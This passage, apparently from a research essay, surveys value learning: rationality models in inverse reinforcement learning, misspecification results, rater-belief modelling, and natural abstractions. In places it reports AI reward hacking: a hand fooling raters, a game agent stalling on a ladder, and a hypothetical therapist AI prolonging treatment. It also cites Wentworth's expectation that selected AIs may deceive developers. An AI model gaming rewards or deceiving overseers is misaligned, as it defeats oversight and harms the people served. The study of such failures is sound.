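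*Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents Within a Bayesian Theory* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021), a follow-up with more participants, added slips of the hand and temporary confusion about the goal to the model. The model's guesses had a correlation with people's guesses of 0.87 in the maze (18 people) and 0.86 with the blocks (27 people). In one maze, the agent wants the red gem but wastes its only key on the first of two doors. People guess "red" as soon as that door opens, even though the agent can no longer reach the red gem. The Boltzmann model's guess shifts towards yellow, the only gem within reach. When an agent trying to spell "pear" with the blocks stacks "paer", the Boltzmann model favours "reap", which takes fewer moves to fix.

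However, the Boltzmann model did slightly better than the full model on simple slips in the maze. It also did well on the blocks when a planning mistake took only a move or two to undo, because such a small mistake looks much like noise. The full model does better when people make large or irreversible mistakes.

### Biases learned from data

Nobody has a complete list of human biases, so Shah, Gundotra and colleagues tried to learn the rationality model itself in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019). They trained a neural network to output a policy given a map and a reward function. To infer someone's rewards, they froze the network and adjusted the reward function until its policy matched that person's behaviour.

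To avoid the impossibility result, the method assumes that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. It also assumes either that the system sees some tasks for which it already knows the person's rewards, or that the person is close to optimal. Training the network first to imitate an optimal planner builds in the assumption of near-optimality.

The tests used simulated demonstrators in 14 × 14 grids with seven rewarded squares. Some planned optimally, while others were short-sighted, overconfident, underconfident or prone to hyperbolic discounting. Each type also had a noisy version. The score is the reward a perfect planner would collect by pursuing the inferred rewards, as a share of the maximum possible.

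| Where the planner comes from | Average score |
|---|---|
| Assume the demonstrator is optimal | 67.0% |
| Assume the Boltzmann rule | 79.7% |
| Learn it from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Start from an optimal planner, then learn planner and rewards together | 86.4% |
| Learn planner and rewards together from scratch | 2.6% |

The last method was the best at predicting what demonstrators would do in new grids. It predicted 72% of the optimal demonstrator's actions, against 64% for the version that started from an optimal planner. But the rewards it inferred were almost useless, scoring 2.6% for every demonstrator. The identical scores suggest that the rewards were unrelated to the behaviour and that the network had captured the behaviour entirely in the planner.

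Learning the planner also lowers performance. When the demonstrator was optimal, reward inference scored 98.1% with an exact planner and 86.9% with the network trained on known rewards. In 2019, Shah and colleagues concluded that this loss outweighed the benefit of flexibility, though they expected better neural planners to reduce it. The impossibility result would still apply to the version trained from scratch, even with a better planner. All the methods for learning the planner also assume that a person's biases stay the same across tasks, which may not be true of real people.

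### What a rater believes the AI did

Much of the evidence developers now collect about values consists of people rating what an AI did, and raters can misjudge what it did. In a 2017 experiment, an AI was supposed to grasp a ball with a simulated hand. Raters watching a video sometimes thought the hand had grasped the ball when the hand was only in front of it, and they rewarded the wrong behaviour. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose treating the rating as a judgment of what the rater thought had happened. If we know that the rater believed the hand had grasped the ball, we can infer from a good rating that grasping is good.

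Their *human belief model* has four parts:

- a list of the features that the rater cares about
- an *ontology* λ, which gives how strongly each feature is really present in a piece of behaviour
- a belief function ε, which gives how strongly the rater believes each feature is present, given what they saw
- a set V of the feature weights that the designers consider possible.

The rater's actual weights R are unknown. For behaviour ξ, of which the rater sees observation o,

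true value of ξ = Σ λᵢ(ξ) × Rᵢ

rater's score for o = Σ εᵢ(o) × Rᵢ

where the sums run over the features. We know the scores and the belief function, so we can try to solve the second equation for R and put the answer into the first. In one of Lang and Forré's examples, a child called Alice cares about four things in a story: rule-breaking, non-linear storytelling, scariness and moral lessons. Her scores for four suitably different stories give four equations, which are enough to find all four weights.

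The method can also correct ratings that rest on a mistake. Suppose a rater gives a program 3 points because it works, without noticing its security hole. If the rater never notices a hole in any program, we can't learn from the scores how much holes matter, and a system could even infer that the rater likes them. But if the rater spots a hole in a second program that works equally well and gives it −2, then a hole must lower the score by 5 points, and the first program should also have scored −2. We can make this correction even if the rater never notices the first program's hole, as long as we know they missed it.

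Lang and Forré define the *ambiguity* as whatever the scores leave undecided about true value. Write E for the map from weights to scores, and Λ for the map from weights to true values. Then

ambiguity = Λ(ker E ∩ V)

Here ker E is the set of weight changes that leave every score unchanged. The belief model is *complete* if no change in ker E that V allows would affect the true value of any behaviour, and the ambiguity then vanishes. One way to guarantee this is for the rater's beliefs to be varied enough that the true features of every possible behaviour are a weighted sum of feature combinations the rater believes they have seen.

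In practice, raters must notice each kind of problem that can occur at least some of the time. This is easier than understanding everything, but an AI much more capable than its raters might cause harms that none of them recognises. Prior knowledge can sometimes make up for missing information. For example, if we knew that Alice's weights for scariness and moral lessons were equal and opposite, three of the stories would be enough.

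All of this assumes that we know the rater's features and beliefs exactly, which is unrealistic. Lang and Forré relax this requirement with *belief model covering*. A model covers the true one if, for any weights the true model allows, it has weights that produce the same scores and the same true values, even if its features are quite different. Lang and Forré prove that if a covering model is also complete, any weights in it that reproduce the rater's scores give the true values, so we would not need to know the rater's own features.

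However, a more flexible model may leave more ambiguity. In another of their examples, a robot hand has to press a button on a 2 × 2 grid. The rater sees the grid only from below and doesn't care whether the scene is mirrored or rotated. A model that gives every exact position its own reward covers the rater's model, but it is not complete, because some mirror-image positions look the same from below. Requiring mirrored and rotated positions to have equal rewards removes the ambiguity.

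Lang and Forré suggest getting a covering model in practice by using the internal activations of a large neural network as the features. Covering holds if some linear map turns these activations into the rater's features and gets both the facts and the rater's beliefs right.

1. Run one copy of the network on the full record of what the AI did, to play the part of λ.
2. Make a second copy represent only what the rater would believe, to play the part of ε. One could show it only what the rater saw, prompt it to think like a typical evaluator, or use an earlier and less capable version of the network.
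3. Fit a linear reward function to the second copy's activations so that it reproduces the rater's scores.
4. Apply that reward function to the first copy's activations.

Lang and Forré call the proposal preliminary and report no experiment. The second step is the most doubtful, because a prompt may change what a network writes without changing what it represents internally. In step 3, if no weights reproduce the scores, the model doesn't cover the rater's own model. But a good fit wouldn't show that the inferred values are right, because the weights might be making up for mistakes about the rater's beliefs. The main theory also assumes that raters give exact scores. They more often choose between two answers, which at best determines the scores up to a constant. With ordinary network activations, even this constant can distort the inferred values.

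Other researchers have tried different approaches since 2019. Some use language models to predict what a person would say, and Lang and Forré mention 2025 work on influencing raters to behave more like the designers' model of them.

### Inferring some values from others

Even a perfect account of people's biases and beliefs would leave out the values they never get a chance to express. For example, most of us would hate to find a scorpion in the bedroom, but few of us have ever shown it by running away from one. De Font-Reaulx calls the task of predicting such values the *value generalization problem*.

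De Font-Reaulx's answer is that values have a rational structure. We want many things because they lead to other things we want, so an AI that knows some of our values and beliefs can work out more. With the terms rearranged, the proposed formula for the value of an outcome o is

V(o) = r(o) + Σ [V(x) − V(not x)] × [P(x | o) − P(x | not o)]

where r(o) is the value of o for its own sake, the sum runs over the outcomes x that o affects, and P stands for the person's own probabilities. Someone who dislikes having the flu will value a vaccination to the extent that they think it lowers their risk. If they believe they are immune, it is worth nothing to them. The inference also runs the other way, from seeing someone get vaccinated to concluding that they want to avoid the flu.

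We can apply the formula to the driver, using the earlier estimate that a seat belt prevents one death in eight million trips. If the driver values their life at $8 million and the bother of buckling up at ten cents, wearing the belt is worth $1.00 − $0.10 = 90 cents a trip. If the driver rounds the risk down to zero, wearing the belt is worth minus ten cents. The formula works in both cases only if we know what the driver believes. From the 90 cents alone, we can't distinguish a driver who values their life at $8 million from one who values it at $4 million and thinks the belt is twice as effective.

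An AI also has to choose which value to act on. De Font-Reaulx gives the example of a smoker who falsely thinks smoking is harmless, and leaves open whether an AI should help this person smoke.

The scorpion is a fairly easy test, because an AI could predict that dislike from how other people react to scorpions. De Font-Reaulx argues that predicting from other people's reactions fails for unprecedented outcomes, such as new technologies and new kinds of catastrophe. The structure should help most with catastrophes, since they would destroy so many things people already care about that the details hardly matter. It is harder to predict how someone would choose between two pleasant but unfamiliar cities. People have no settled beliefs about what living in either would be like, so the AI would have to predict their beliefs as well.

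De Font-Reaulx also concludes that human values are not irreducibly complex, which goes further than the argument supports. People could calculate expected value, as evidence from neuroscience suggests they do, from a long and untidy list of things they value for their own sake. The objection that IRL would mistake being vaccinated for something rewarding in itself is also too strong. An IRL system whose world model includes the flu can assign the reward to staying healthy, because the value of an action includes the value of its consequences.

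The paper includes no experiment. To test the idea, researchers could learn some of a person's values, use the formula to predict how that person would rate unfamiliar outcomes, and check whether the prediction is more accurate than one based on other people's ratings. They would probably also need a model of biases, because the formula gives a seat belt one value for a given set of beliefs, but people in Slovic and colleagues' study responded differently to single-trip and lifetime risk figures.

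## How wrong can the rationality model be?

Every rationality model leaves something out, so designers need to know how an omission affects their results, and they can't learn this from good predictions alone. Steinhardt calls a model *misspecified* if no setting of its parameters matches the process that produced the data. If some setting does match, training on enough data will generally find it and infer the hidden variables correctly. Otherwise, training still returns the setting that predicts best, which can depend on where the data came from.

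### A straight line through a curve

Steinhardt gives the example of fitting a straight line to data that follow a curve. The curve y = x² is a simple case.

1. Collect thousands of points with x between 0 and 1. The best line is y = x − 0.17, which is never wrong by more than 0.17.
2. Use that line to predict y at x = 10. It gives 9.8, and the right answer is 100.
3. Collect the points between 2 and 3 instead. The best line is now y = 5x − 6.17, which fits just as well as the first line did and predicts 43.8 at x = 10.
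4. Collect them between −1 and 0. The slope is now −1, so anyone who reads the slope as the effect of x on y will conclude that x lowers y.

More points from the same stretch would not help, because the data are already plentiful and there is no true slope to find. In overfitting, by contrast, a model has too little data and fits the noise.

A person's wants may well have a true value, but a misspecified model can still get it wrong. Suppose a model infers shoppers' utilities from the drinks they buy, without data on the temperature. People like cold drinks on warm days. The model may attribute the change in purchases to something else correlated with warm weather, become less certain about everyone's tastes, or move the utilities closer together so that noise can explain the change. Steinhardt warns that a variable called "the utility function" isn't necessarily the shopper's utility function.

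### Three ways to misread a person

Steinhardt and Evans apply this argument to IRL and describe three things that an observer can misunderstand.

A rationality model can be wrong about which actions the person could have taken. A driver with a broken seat belt will seem to dislike seat belts if the observer thinks the belt works. Even recognising an action involves assumptions. If a pilot is attacked and hits back by reflex, labelling the blow as a choice in software assumes that reflexes express values.

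The model can also be wrong about what the person knew. An observer who assumes that people know everything relevant will misread someone heading for a closed shop, as in the earlier example of Beth, and may conclude that someone who keeps forgetting passwords wants to reset them. The observer can also lack information. Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026) point out in *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that datasets in fields such as healthcare may omit things that the decision-maker saw, so that sensible decisions look like mistakes and IRL learns misleading rewards. They look for the smallest change to the recorded observations that would make the expert's actions optimal.

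The last is the person's long-term plans. Suppose someone spends 99 days on a boring task to achieve something important on day 100. A model in which they enjoy boring tasks is right 99% of the time. A model that includes their goal could be right every time, but a few small flaws would bring it below 99%, and the worse explanation would then predict more accurately. Steinhardt and Evans accept that the details of how the person works might reveal the goal. They are wary of relying on this, because language models that ignored grammatical structure had predicted text better than models built around it.

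Their simulation of procrastination shows how confident a misspecified model can become. Alice has nine days to do a tedious task. A rational person would do it on the first day or never, because waiting only makes the reward slightly smaller. After Alice has waited six days, a model that assumes noisy rationality is very confident that the reward isn't worth the effort to her. When she does the task on the last day, the estimate returns roughly to where it started, because the model now treats her whole record as noise. A model that allows for hyperbolic discounting never becomes confident that the reward isn't worth the effort to her.

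### Errors that IRL does and does not tolerate

These examples show that misspecification can do harm, but not how large an error has to be before it does. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, study this mathematically. Let f be the rationality model that the designers assume and g the one that the person really follows. Apart from some technical conditions, f tolerates g up to an error of ε if

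f(R₁) = g(R₂) implies d(R₁, R₂) ≤ ε

for all the reward functions R₁ and R₂ under consideration. Here R₂ is what the person wants, R₁ is what the AI infers, and d is the distance between them.

The distance compares how the two reward functions rank policies. It is 0 if they rank all policies the same way, 1 if the rankings are opposite, and about 0.5 if they are unrelated. To calculate it, Skalse and Abate first remove differences that don't affect the ranking, such as shaping and overall scale. A small distance guarantees that an AI pursuing one reward function loses little reward as measured by the other.

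The Boltzmann rule tolerates exactly those errors where the person acts as the rule would predict for a slightly different reward function. It therefore tolerates any mistake about β, provided the true β is positive, because doubling β has the same effect as doubling every reward. This is consistent with the earlier finding that overestimating β does harm, because Skalse and Abate assume that the AI sees the person's whole policy. An AI that has seen only four trips needs β to determine how much to infer from them.

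Any error in the assumed discount factor, however small, can make the inferred reward function as far from the truth as an unrelated one. Skalse and Abate explain why with a three-state world, to which we add numbers here. A traveller can go straight to a destination, which earns 1, or take a detour whose two legs each earn 0. The traveller has a discount factor of 0.9 and tends to go straight. An AI that assumes a discount factor of 0.89 could explain this with a reward of 1 for going straight, −178 for the first leg of the detour and +200 for the second. At 0.89, the detour is worth −178 + 0.89 × 200 = 0, so the fit is perfect. At 0.9, it is worth −178 + 0.9 × 200 = 2, more than the 1 for going straight, so an AI that plans with these rewards and the correct discount factor will take the detour.

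With larger rewards, an even smaller gap between the discount factors would produce the same result. Skalse and Abate note that published estimates of people's discount rates vary considerably, so some gap is almost certain. Their theorem covers almost any model with exponential discounting. They leave open whether a similar result holds for hyperbolic discounting.

Mistakes about how the world works are just as dangerous. In one example, a person walks on a slippery grid, where a step to the right is equally likely to take them straight right, up and right, or down and right. One reward function gives 1 for any of these moves. A second gives −1 for moving straight right and 2 for each diagonal, which also averages 1. Both give the opposite rewards for moves to the left, so they produce identical behaviour on the slippery grid. On a grid with good grip, the first favours going right and the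 second favours going left. An AI that is wrong about the grip may therefore infer the opposite of what the person wants. For the proof, it is enough that the assumed and real dynamics differ for one action in one state.

Skalse and Abate also show that the Boltzmann rule cannot guarantee accurate inference if the observed behaviour differs even slightly from what the rule predicts. With β = 1, a driver who prefers the belt by 0.01 wears it on 50.25% of trips, and one who prefers to go without by 0.01 wears it on 49.75%, so opposite preferences produce almost the same behaviour. This matters little if such weak preferences are rare. But requiring reward functions to have a minimum size doesn't remove the problem, because a function's size can come entirely from its shaping terms, which cancel out.

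### When small errors stay small

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) are more optimistic in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, though they also begin with a negative result. They measure the error in the human model by its KL divergence from the person's real policy, which is zero when the two are identical. When actions are continuous, for any dataset they can construct a person whose behaviour is as close as we like to the assumed model, but whose inferred reward parameters have a squared error more than half of the largest possible.

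The construction is contrived. In the example, the person follows the assumed model unless their tastes lie at one extreme. In that case, they become a billion times more likely to pick an action from a tiny range, which happens to contain the only action in the dataset. Real biases are unlikely to coincide with the data in this way.

Hong and colleagues then prove that, under two assumptions,

expected squared error in the reward parameters ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence

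where the average is over the states the person visits. Halving the model's error therefore halves the bound. One assumption is that a single reward function fits the data best. The other is *strong log-concavity*, which means roughly that an action can't become less attractive as a reward parameter rises and then more attractive again as it rises further. The constant c measures how sharply the fit worsens as the parameters move away from their best values. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation task in which log-concavity fails.

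The guarantee can be weak in practice. For a mistaken discount factor, with two actions and rewards no larger than 1, their bound on the KL divergence is

4 × |γ₁ − γ₂| / ((1 − γ₁)(1 − γ₂))

For discount factors of 0.89 and 0.9, this comes to 3.6. With a divergence that large, the model would typically give the person's choices about a fortieth of their real probability. So most of the reassurance has to come from experiments.

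Hong and colleagues simulated people in three small grid worlds who could head for a distant goal, whose value had to be inferred, or take a nearer reward of 1. Some underestimated how often their moves would go astray, and others were too impatient. In a moon-landing game, the position of the landing pad had to be inferred. The researchers simulated pilots who misjudged the engines or were still learning, and recorded ten real people, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had flown far enough sideways. They then changed the assumed model of the player step by step, from near-perfect play towards an imitation of the real players. In every case, the error in the inferred reward shrank as the model improved, and small errors in the model never led to disastrous inferences.

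However, each of these tasks had only one unknown number. An AI looking for the position of a landing pad cannot arrive at something like −178 and +200.

### Why both results hold

Skalse and Abate's definition considers the worst case, so a single bizarre reward function is enough for a model to fail. Hong and colleagues bound the average error within a family of reward functions, assuming that one function fits better than all the others. That assumption excludes any family that contains both the traveller's real rewards and a shaped version of them, because the two fit equally well.

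Suppose we know that every reward in the traveller's case lies between −1 and 1. Then a discount factor that is wrong by 0.01 can change the value of the detour by at most 0.01, and the AI still goes straight. Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the reward functions may avoid their negative results, as long as the true reward function is still allowed.

*Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) warns that too simple a formula for the rewards can bias the estimates and invalidate forecasts about new circumstances. More flexible formulas reduce this risk, but they also allow strange reward functions that simpler formulas rule out. Flexibility doesn't help if the person makes decisions differently from how the model assumes. In that case, according to *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025),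 the calculation still gives a well-defined reward function, but it may not be the person's.

The two groups also measure error differently. In their longer article, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Skalse and Abate object that Hong and colleagues use the ordinary distance between reward functions. By that measure, preferring the belt by 0.01 and preferring to go without by 0.01 are very close. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that better measures exist and that some new environments would magnify a small disagreement about rewards. Their bound therefore doesn't guarantee that an AI will behave well in a new environment.

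*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives such a guarantee for a person who is slightly mistaken about the goal but otherwise follows the assumed model. The person's losses grow with the square of the mistake, so halving the mistake quarters the loss. With enough data, the learned reward does about as well in new environments as the person would. Skalse and Abate's theorem is also robust to this kind of error. For a designer, the kind of error seems to matter more than its size. A wrong β is mostly harmless, but a discount factor that is wrong in the second decimal place can be harmful, depending on which rewards the system can consider.

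### Treating means as ends

Some slight errors are disastrous even when the rewards look ordinary. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives the example of an assistant that sees Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. In the second case, healthier ice cream would serve her better than more vegetables.

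The *reward* of a state is what a person gets from being in it, while its *value* also counts what they can expect afterwards. Marklund and colleagues say that a learned reward function *conflates* the two if, apart from its scale and an added constant,

learned reward = (1 − δ) × reward + δ × value

where δ, the degree of conflation, is more than 0 and at most 1. Their example has three states:

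- The common state has a reward of 0. Each attempt to leave it succeeds with a small probability ε.
- The instrumental goal has a reward of −1. The AI can stay there or move on.
- The terminal goal has a large reward M. After reaching it, the AI goes back to the common state.

The best policy is to keep moving, which earns ε(M − 1)/(1 + 2ε) per step on average. With M = 20 and ε = 1/15, this is about 1.12. The worst policy is to stop at the instrumental goal, which earns −1 per step.

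But the instrumental goal has a high value, because it is one step away from the large reward. If we set the value of the common state to 0, the instrumental goal has a value of 16.8 and the terminal goal 18.9. Suppose the learned reward is 85% true reward and 15% value. The learned reward at the instrumental goal is then 0.85 × (−1) + 0.15 × 16.8, or about 1.67. An AI that stays there collects 1.67 per step, while one that keeps moving averages 1.26. So the AI stays, and the person gets −1 per step, the worst possible result.

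With these numbers, the AI's behaviour changes when conflation reaches about 13%. With M = 1,000 and ε = 1/1,000, it changes at about 0.2%. Marklund and colleagues prove that any fixed degree of conflation, however small, leads to the worst policy if M is large enough and ε small enough.

Rewarding progress is harmless in shaping because the reward is subtracted when the driver leaves a state, so the driver gains nothing by waiting there. In Marklund and colleagues' example, the AI collects the reward again at every step, so it can gain by waiting.

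A wrong rationality model can cause this kind of conflation. Developers often ask people to compare short clips of behaviour, and assume that people add up the rewards within each clip. But people may also consider what is likely to happen after each clip. Marklund and colleagues prove that if they do, and each comparison is between two single steps from the same state, the learned reward is the value plus a constant. This complete conflation leads to the worst policy when ε = 1/15 and M is more than about 1.08. Longer clips give a mixture of reward and value. IRL that models the person as planning ahead can in principle avoid this, as in the earlier example of vaccination and flu, but only if it models the person's plans and beliefs correctly.

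The danger arises when the highly rewarding states are hard to revisit and a valuable but unrewarding state is easy to stay in. In a 2018 experiment with the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, an AI with a learned reward function climbed a ladder on the way to a key and stayed on the top rung indefinitely. Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder. The therapist learns that getting a patient to resist a compulsion for one minute is good, and repeats the exercise forever because a cured patient would stop coming. Their theorems about the worst policy cover only the three-state example, and they expect real conflation to be messier than their formula.

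### Does the single-model design escape these errors?

A capable learner avoids some of these problems. One commenter on Steinhardt's essay argues that such a learner would stop fitting a line to an obvious curve and try other shapes until one fit. That is a fair point about prediction, since a large network could learn from data that Alice puts things off, or that drink sales depend on the weather, without anyone choosing a discount factor or a list of causes.

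Errors about values can still be there, but they are harder to see. The network might contain one variable for how much Alice wants to finish the task and another for how pleased she is to be making progress, and both would help predict what she does. If engineers make the second one the AI's goal, they repeat the mistake from the three-state example. In the separate-layer design, engineers at least write down the assumption that links wants to behaviour, so other people can criticise it or see what happens when they change the discount factor. A full world model may also contain more to get wrong. Bellot and colleagues note that it includes the relationships among many other variables as well as the reward, and that behaviour only partly determines those relationships too.

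Steinhardt proposes judging a latent variable by whether it predicts well across a wide range of hypothetical situations, not only in the one that supplied the data. This would help in both designs, though it isn't clear how to train for it, since nobody observes the hypothetical situations. It also wouldn't settle every case. Steinhardt and Evans describe Bob, a long-term smoker who would go on smoking even if there were a treatment that always worked. The theory that Bob values smoking makes accurate predictions in many hypothetical situations, yet Bob may smoke only because of the addiction. Even if a single predictive model could forecast every cigarette and contained an accurate variable for craving, engineers would still have to decide whether a craving counts as something Bob values. Steinhardt and Evans discuss the suggestion of relying on the choices people make after careful reflection,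 but designers would then have to add to either design the assumption that those choices express a person's values.

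## Does a model that predicts people well contain their values?

In one sense, a good enough predictor of people must contain their values, because people act partly on those values. But as Wentworth's molecule-by-molecule simulation showed, this is little use if nobody can find the values inside the model. *Alignment By Default* calls the way a model represents values an *embedding*. A simple embedding is the useful kind, because engineers could then read the values off the model's internal state.

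### From trees to values

Wentworth is hopeful because networks trained only to predict already have simple embeddings for some complicated things, such as trees. This happens across various architectures and datasets, so Wentworth attributes it to the concept rather than to any particular network. "Tree" is a *natural abstraction*, meaning it summarises the features of a tree that affect things far away. The exact position of a cell inside the trunk makes no detectable difference to someone across the road, so a network with limited capacity saves much of that capacity by keeping only the summary.

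Wentworth expects "human" to be a simple concept, with values as one fairly separate part of it, roughly as branching patterns are part of the concept "tree". One objection is that human values are a jumble of rules of thumb that happened to help our ancestors reproduce. Wentworth replies that evolution made trees just as messy, and "tree" is still a simple concept.

One weakness of the comparison is that anyone can see how a tree branches, but other people see only what a driver does and says. The same conduct fits many combinations of wants and errors, so a summary of everything about the driver that matters at a distance has to cover the conduct but doesn't have to separate the wants from the errors.

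Wentworth gave three estimates in 2020:

- a 70% chance that a broad class of systems trained to predict, including neural networks, end up with a simple embedding of human values
- a 10–20% chance that, given such an embedding, further training produces an AI that pursues those values
- about a 10% chance that the whole path works in the short term, and perhaps half that in the long term.

The first two multiply to 7–14%, which is consistent with the third.

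Wentworth later described the 70% differently, as the chance that natural abstractions exist and include the *inputs* to human values, meaning the things people care about. By then Wentworth had raised the estimate to at least 85%, but was less certain that values themselves are natural abstractions, mainly because they differ so much between cultures. The claim about inputs is weaker than the essay's claim. A model could have clear concepts of a living driver, a comfortable driver and a car without any variable for how much this driver cares about each. Somebody would still have to tell the AI how much discomfort a small gain in safety is worth.

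### Values or approval?

Even if the predictor has a variable for values, something has to make an AI act on it. Wentworth suggests training a second learner on human feedback, such as labels of "good" and "bad", and hoping that this learner uses the variable.

The labels record what the raters approved of, and a good predictor will probably also have a variable for that approval. For the learner to select the values variable instead, the labels have to be accurate enough to lead to it but too noisy to show that the approval variable fits them better. Wentworth says that there may be no level of noise that meets both conditions.

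Here is an invented example of how the window can close. Suppose that values and approval disagree in 1% of cases, and that only 55% of labels match what the raters approve of. Each case of disagreement then adds an average of about 0.02, or 0.1 × ln(0.55/0.45), to the log-odds in favour of approval.

- With 1,000 labels, there are about ten such cases, and the odds favour approval by only 1.2 to 1. The same labels favour the values variable over an unrelated one by nearly 20,000 to 1. The learner could easily settle on values, especially if that variable is simpler.
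- With 100,000 labels, the odds favour approval by about 500 million to 1.
- With 1,000 labels of which 90% match, the odds favour approval by more than 40 million to 1.

So collecting more labels, or better ones, makes the learner more likely to pick the wrong variable.

A commenter on the essay pointed out that a good predictor will also have concepts for what various groups of people say about values, and that any of these, like approval, might match the labels better than values do. Wentworth agreed and said that basically this worry was behind the low 10–20% estimate. The commenter suggested temporarily removing the concepts of what people say, so that the learner would have to use the concept of values itself, but didn't expect this to work.

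Developers could also try many training objectives and keep the AIs that seem to do what people want. Wentworth expects deception, intentional or not, to be the main way this fails. Keeping the AIs that look good to developers is another way of selecting for approval, and nothing in the scenario would show whether an AI does what people want or only seems to.

Wentworth still thinks this path could be more promising than IRL. At best, IRL learns a utility function that approximates human values, which probably aren't a utility function. If alignment by default works, the AI pursues a basically correct model of human values. It can also design its successors without small errors growing from one generation to the next, though nobody could be sure that alignment by default had worked.

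### The intentional stance

All of this assumes that a predictor would have a variable for something like "wants to stay alive". In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) asks what makes such a description true of anything. Taking the *intentional stance* towards something means treating it as a rational agent, working out which beliefs and desires it ought to have in its situation, and predicting that it will act on them. We could instead use the laws of physics, or assume that the thing will work as designed, which is how we predict when an alarm clock will ring.

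Dennett imagines Martians who can use physics to predict every movement on Wall Street without thinking of anyone as having beliefs or desires. He argues that they would still be missing something real. A broker can order 500 shares of General Motors with many different finger movements and sounds, and the market will respond the same way to all of them. Only a description in terms of beliefs and desires shows what these movements have in common.

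Such a description also needs far less information. In Dennett's example, a woman learns on the phone that someone is bringing the boss home within the hour, and asks them to bring a bottle of wine. An eavesdropper can predict that a car will arrive with two people and a bottle. To make the same prediction, a Martian has to calculate the whole journey, including the braking that avoids a collision five miles away. This supports Wentworth's argument about capacity, because a network that cannot calculate like a Martian would benefit greatly from using the simpler description.

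Dennett considers it beyond doubt that human behaviour has a real pattern that we can describe in terms of beliefs and desires. He is less certain that a matching pattern inside the brain produces the behaviour. He sees some reason to believe it, since a finite brain copes with an almost unlimited range of situations and must have some compact way of representing them, but he doesn't find this reason overwhelming. Similarly, a network's forecasts could fit a description in terms of beliefs and desires without the network having a variable for either.

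The intentional stance also relies on assumptions that cannot be derived from behaviour. Its basic rule is to attribute the desires that an agent ought to have, starting with survival, food, comfort and the absence of pain, and to require a special explanation for anything bizarre or harmful. This makes it hard to conclude that the driver wants to die and wears a seat belt by mistake. Dennett's lectern example suggests a reason to reject the greedy pair as well. We could say that the lectern wants to stay where it is, but we already knew it would stay there, so attributing the desire adds no predictive power.

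Dennett thinks there may be no fact about exactly which desires people have when they deceive themselves or seem to hold contradictory beliefs. If so, no variable in a world model could be the correct representation of those desires.

### Steiner's argument

Steiner wants AI systems to take the intentional stance towards people, and doubts that training them to predict people will achieve it.

Models that assign people clear values fit their behavior badly. If we model people as perfectly rational agents, who have definite wants, we have to conclude that they see some intrinsic value in lottery tickets and in driving without a seat belt. We also have to conclude that they don't care much whether humanity survives, since they aren't doing everything they could to ensure it.

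A model that fits people's behavior well still leaves their values undetermined. Each bias that designers add to the model gives it another way to explain an action without changing the values it attributes to the person. Designers would like a guarantee that training would find people's true values if people really worked as the model assumes. According to Steiner, even fairly mild models of bias soon lose that guarantee.

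Neural networks often have far more adjustable numbers than their data can determine, yet they still generalise well. Engineers encourage this by stopping training early or by *regularisation*, which usually means adding a penalty that steers training towards simpler solutions. If the intentional stance were the obvious way to model people, such methods might lead a network to it. Steiner thinks this is worth trying but expects it to fall short, because the concepts people use for one another are fuzzy and have changed over history, so efficiency alone doesn't single them out. A penalty that favoured them would be so complicated that engineers might have to learn it from data, and then face the same problem again.

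Steiner once assumed that the right model of people would learn their values automatically if engineers trained it for accuracy, but came to suspect that no such model exists. Any model expressive enough to learn human values is also expressive enough to predict people without describing them the way people describe each other. *The artificial intentional stance* concludes that the AI needs information from people about how they understand one another. The AI must also model people at the right level of detail, because with too much detail it would no longer describe them in terms of beliefs and desires.

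Steiner also doubts that anyone could extract values from a model in one piece. *The AI is the model* gives the example of a person who wants to go to the gym. The "gym" in this desire is part of the person's own picture of the world, so a planner can't use the desire without that picture. A utility function that captured everything would be far too large to build, because people care about things like duration and change, and the function would have to score entire histories of the world. The planner would have to keep consulting the model instead, so the "human values" object would be more or less the whole AI.

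This argument is a problem for both designs if each is supposed to produce a self-contained object for a planner to use. It is less of a problem for an AI that uses its world model to predict whether the person would want each plan.

In December 2022, Steiner raised the further problem that there are too many natural abstractions. *Contra Steiner on Too Many Natural Abstractions* replies that some are more natural than others. Its guess is that the most natural one is a minimal model of the values that we would be happy for a powerful AI to pursue. As a commenter objected, this seems to concede that the AI would learn something other than those values. The author replied, without giving an argument, that the minimal model would be safe to use as a target.

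Steiner has shown that a network could predict people without using their concepts, but not that this is likely. Wentworth's estimate leaves a 30% chance that no simple embedding forms. They disagree about what training tends to produce, and Wentworth explains why this matters in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*. If natural abstraction basically works, a fairly short translation connects most human concepts to the AI's own. Otherwise the translation is long, and instilling it would take very high precision. *Abstractions are not Natural* argues that when two systems share concepts, it is almost entirely because the systems are similar. A network trained on human writing at least resembles people in what it has learned from.

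### Are values learned from language?

Beren Millidge draws on neuroscience and machine learning to argue that human values are mostly concepts people learn through language. Millidge calls this hypothesis highly speculative.

1. The brain builds a world model by learning to predict what it senses, which includes a great deal of talk.
2. People constantly discuss and judge one another's conduct, so concepts of right and wrong become prominent in that world model.
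3. The brain's reward system attaches good or bad feelings to these concepts, partly through praise and blame.
4. The person forms habits of thought that put the concepts into practice.

This would explain why people's values are often contradictory and can change after a conversation, which we wouldn't expect if people were maximising a fixed reward function. It would also explain why propaganda works, since repeatedly hearing two ideas together would spread the feeling about one to the other.

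If Millidge is right, language models learn concepts of value much as people do. Getting an AI to pursue those concepts would then be harder than getting it to learn them. The hypothesis also suggests an answer to Steiner. A model that predicts only road footage can represent drivers in any way that works, but one that predicts text has to handle sentences like "She forgot her belt, but she doesn't want to die", which is hard without concepts of forgetting and wanting. When a commenter suggested that more powerful models might use concepts we can't understand, Millidge replied that they would probably learn ours too, because people discuss them in the training data.

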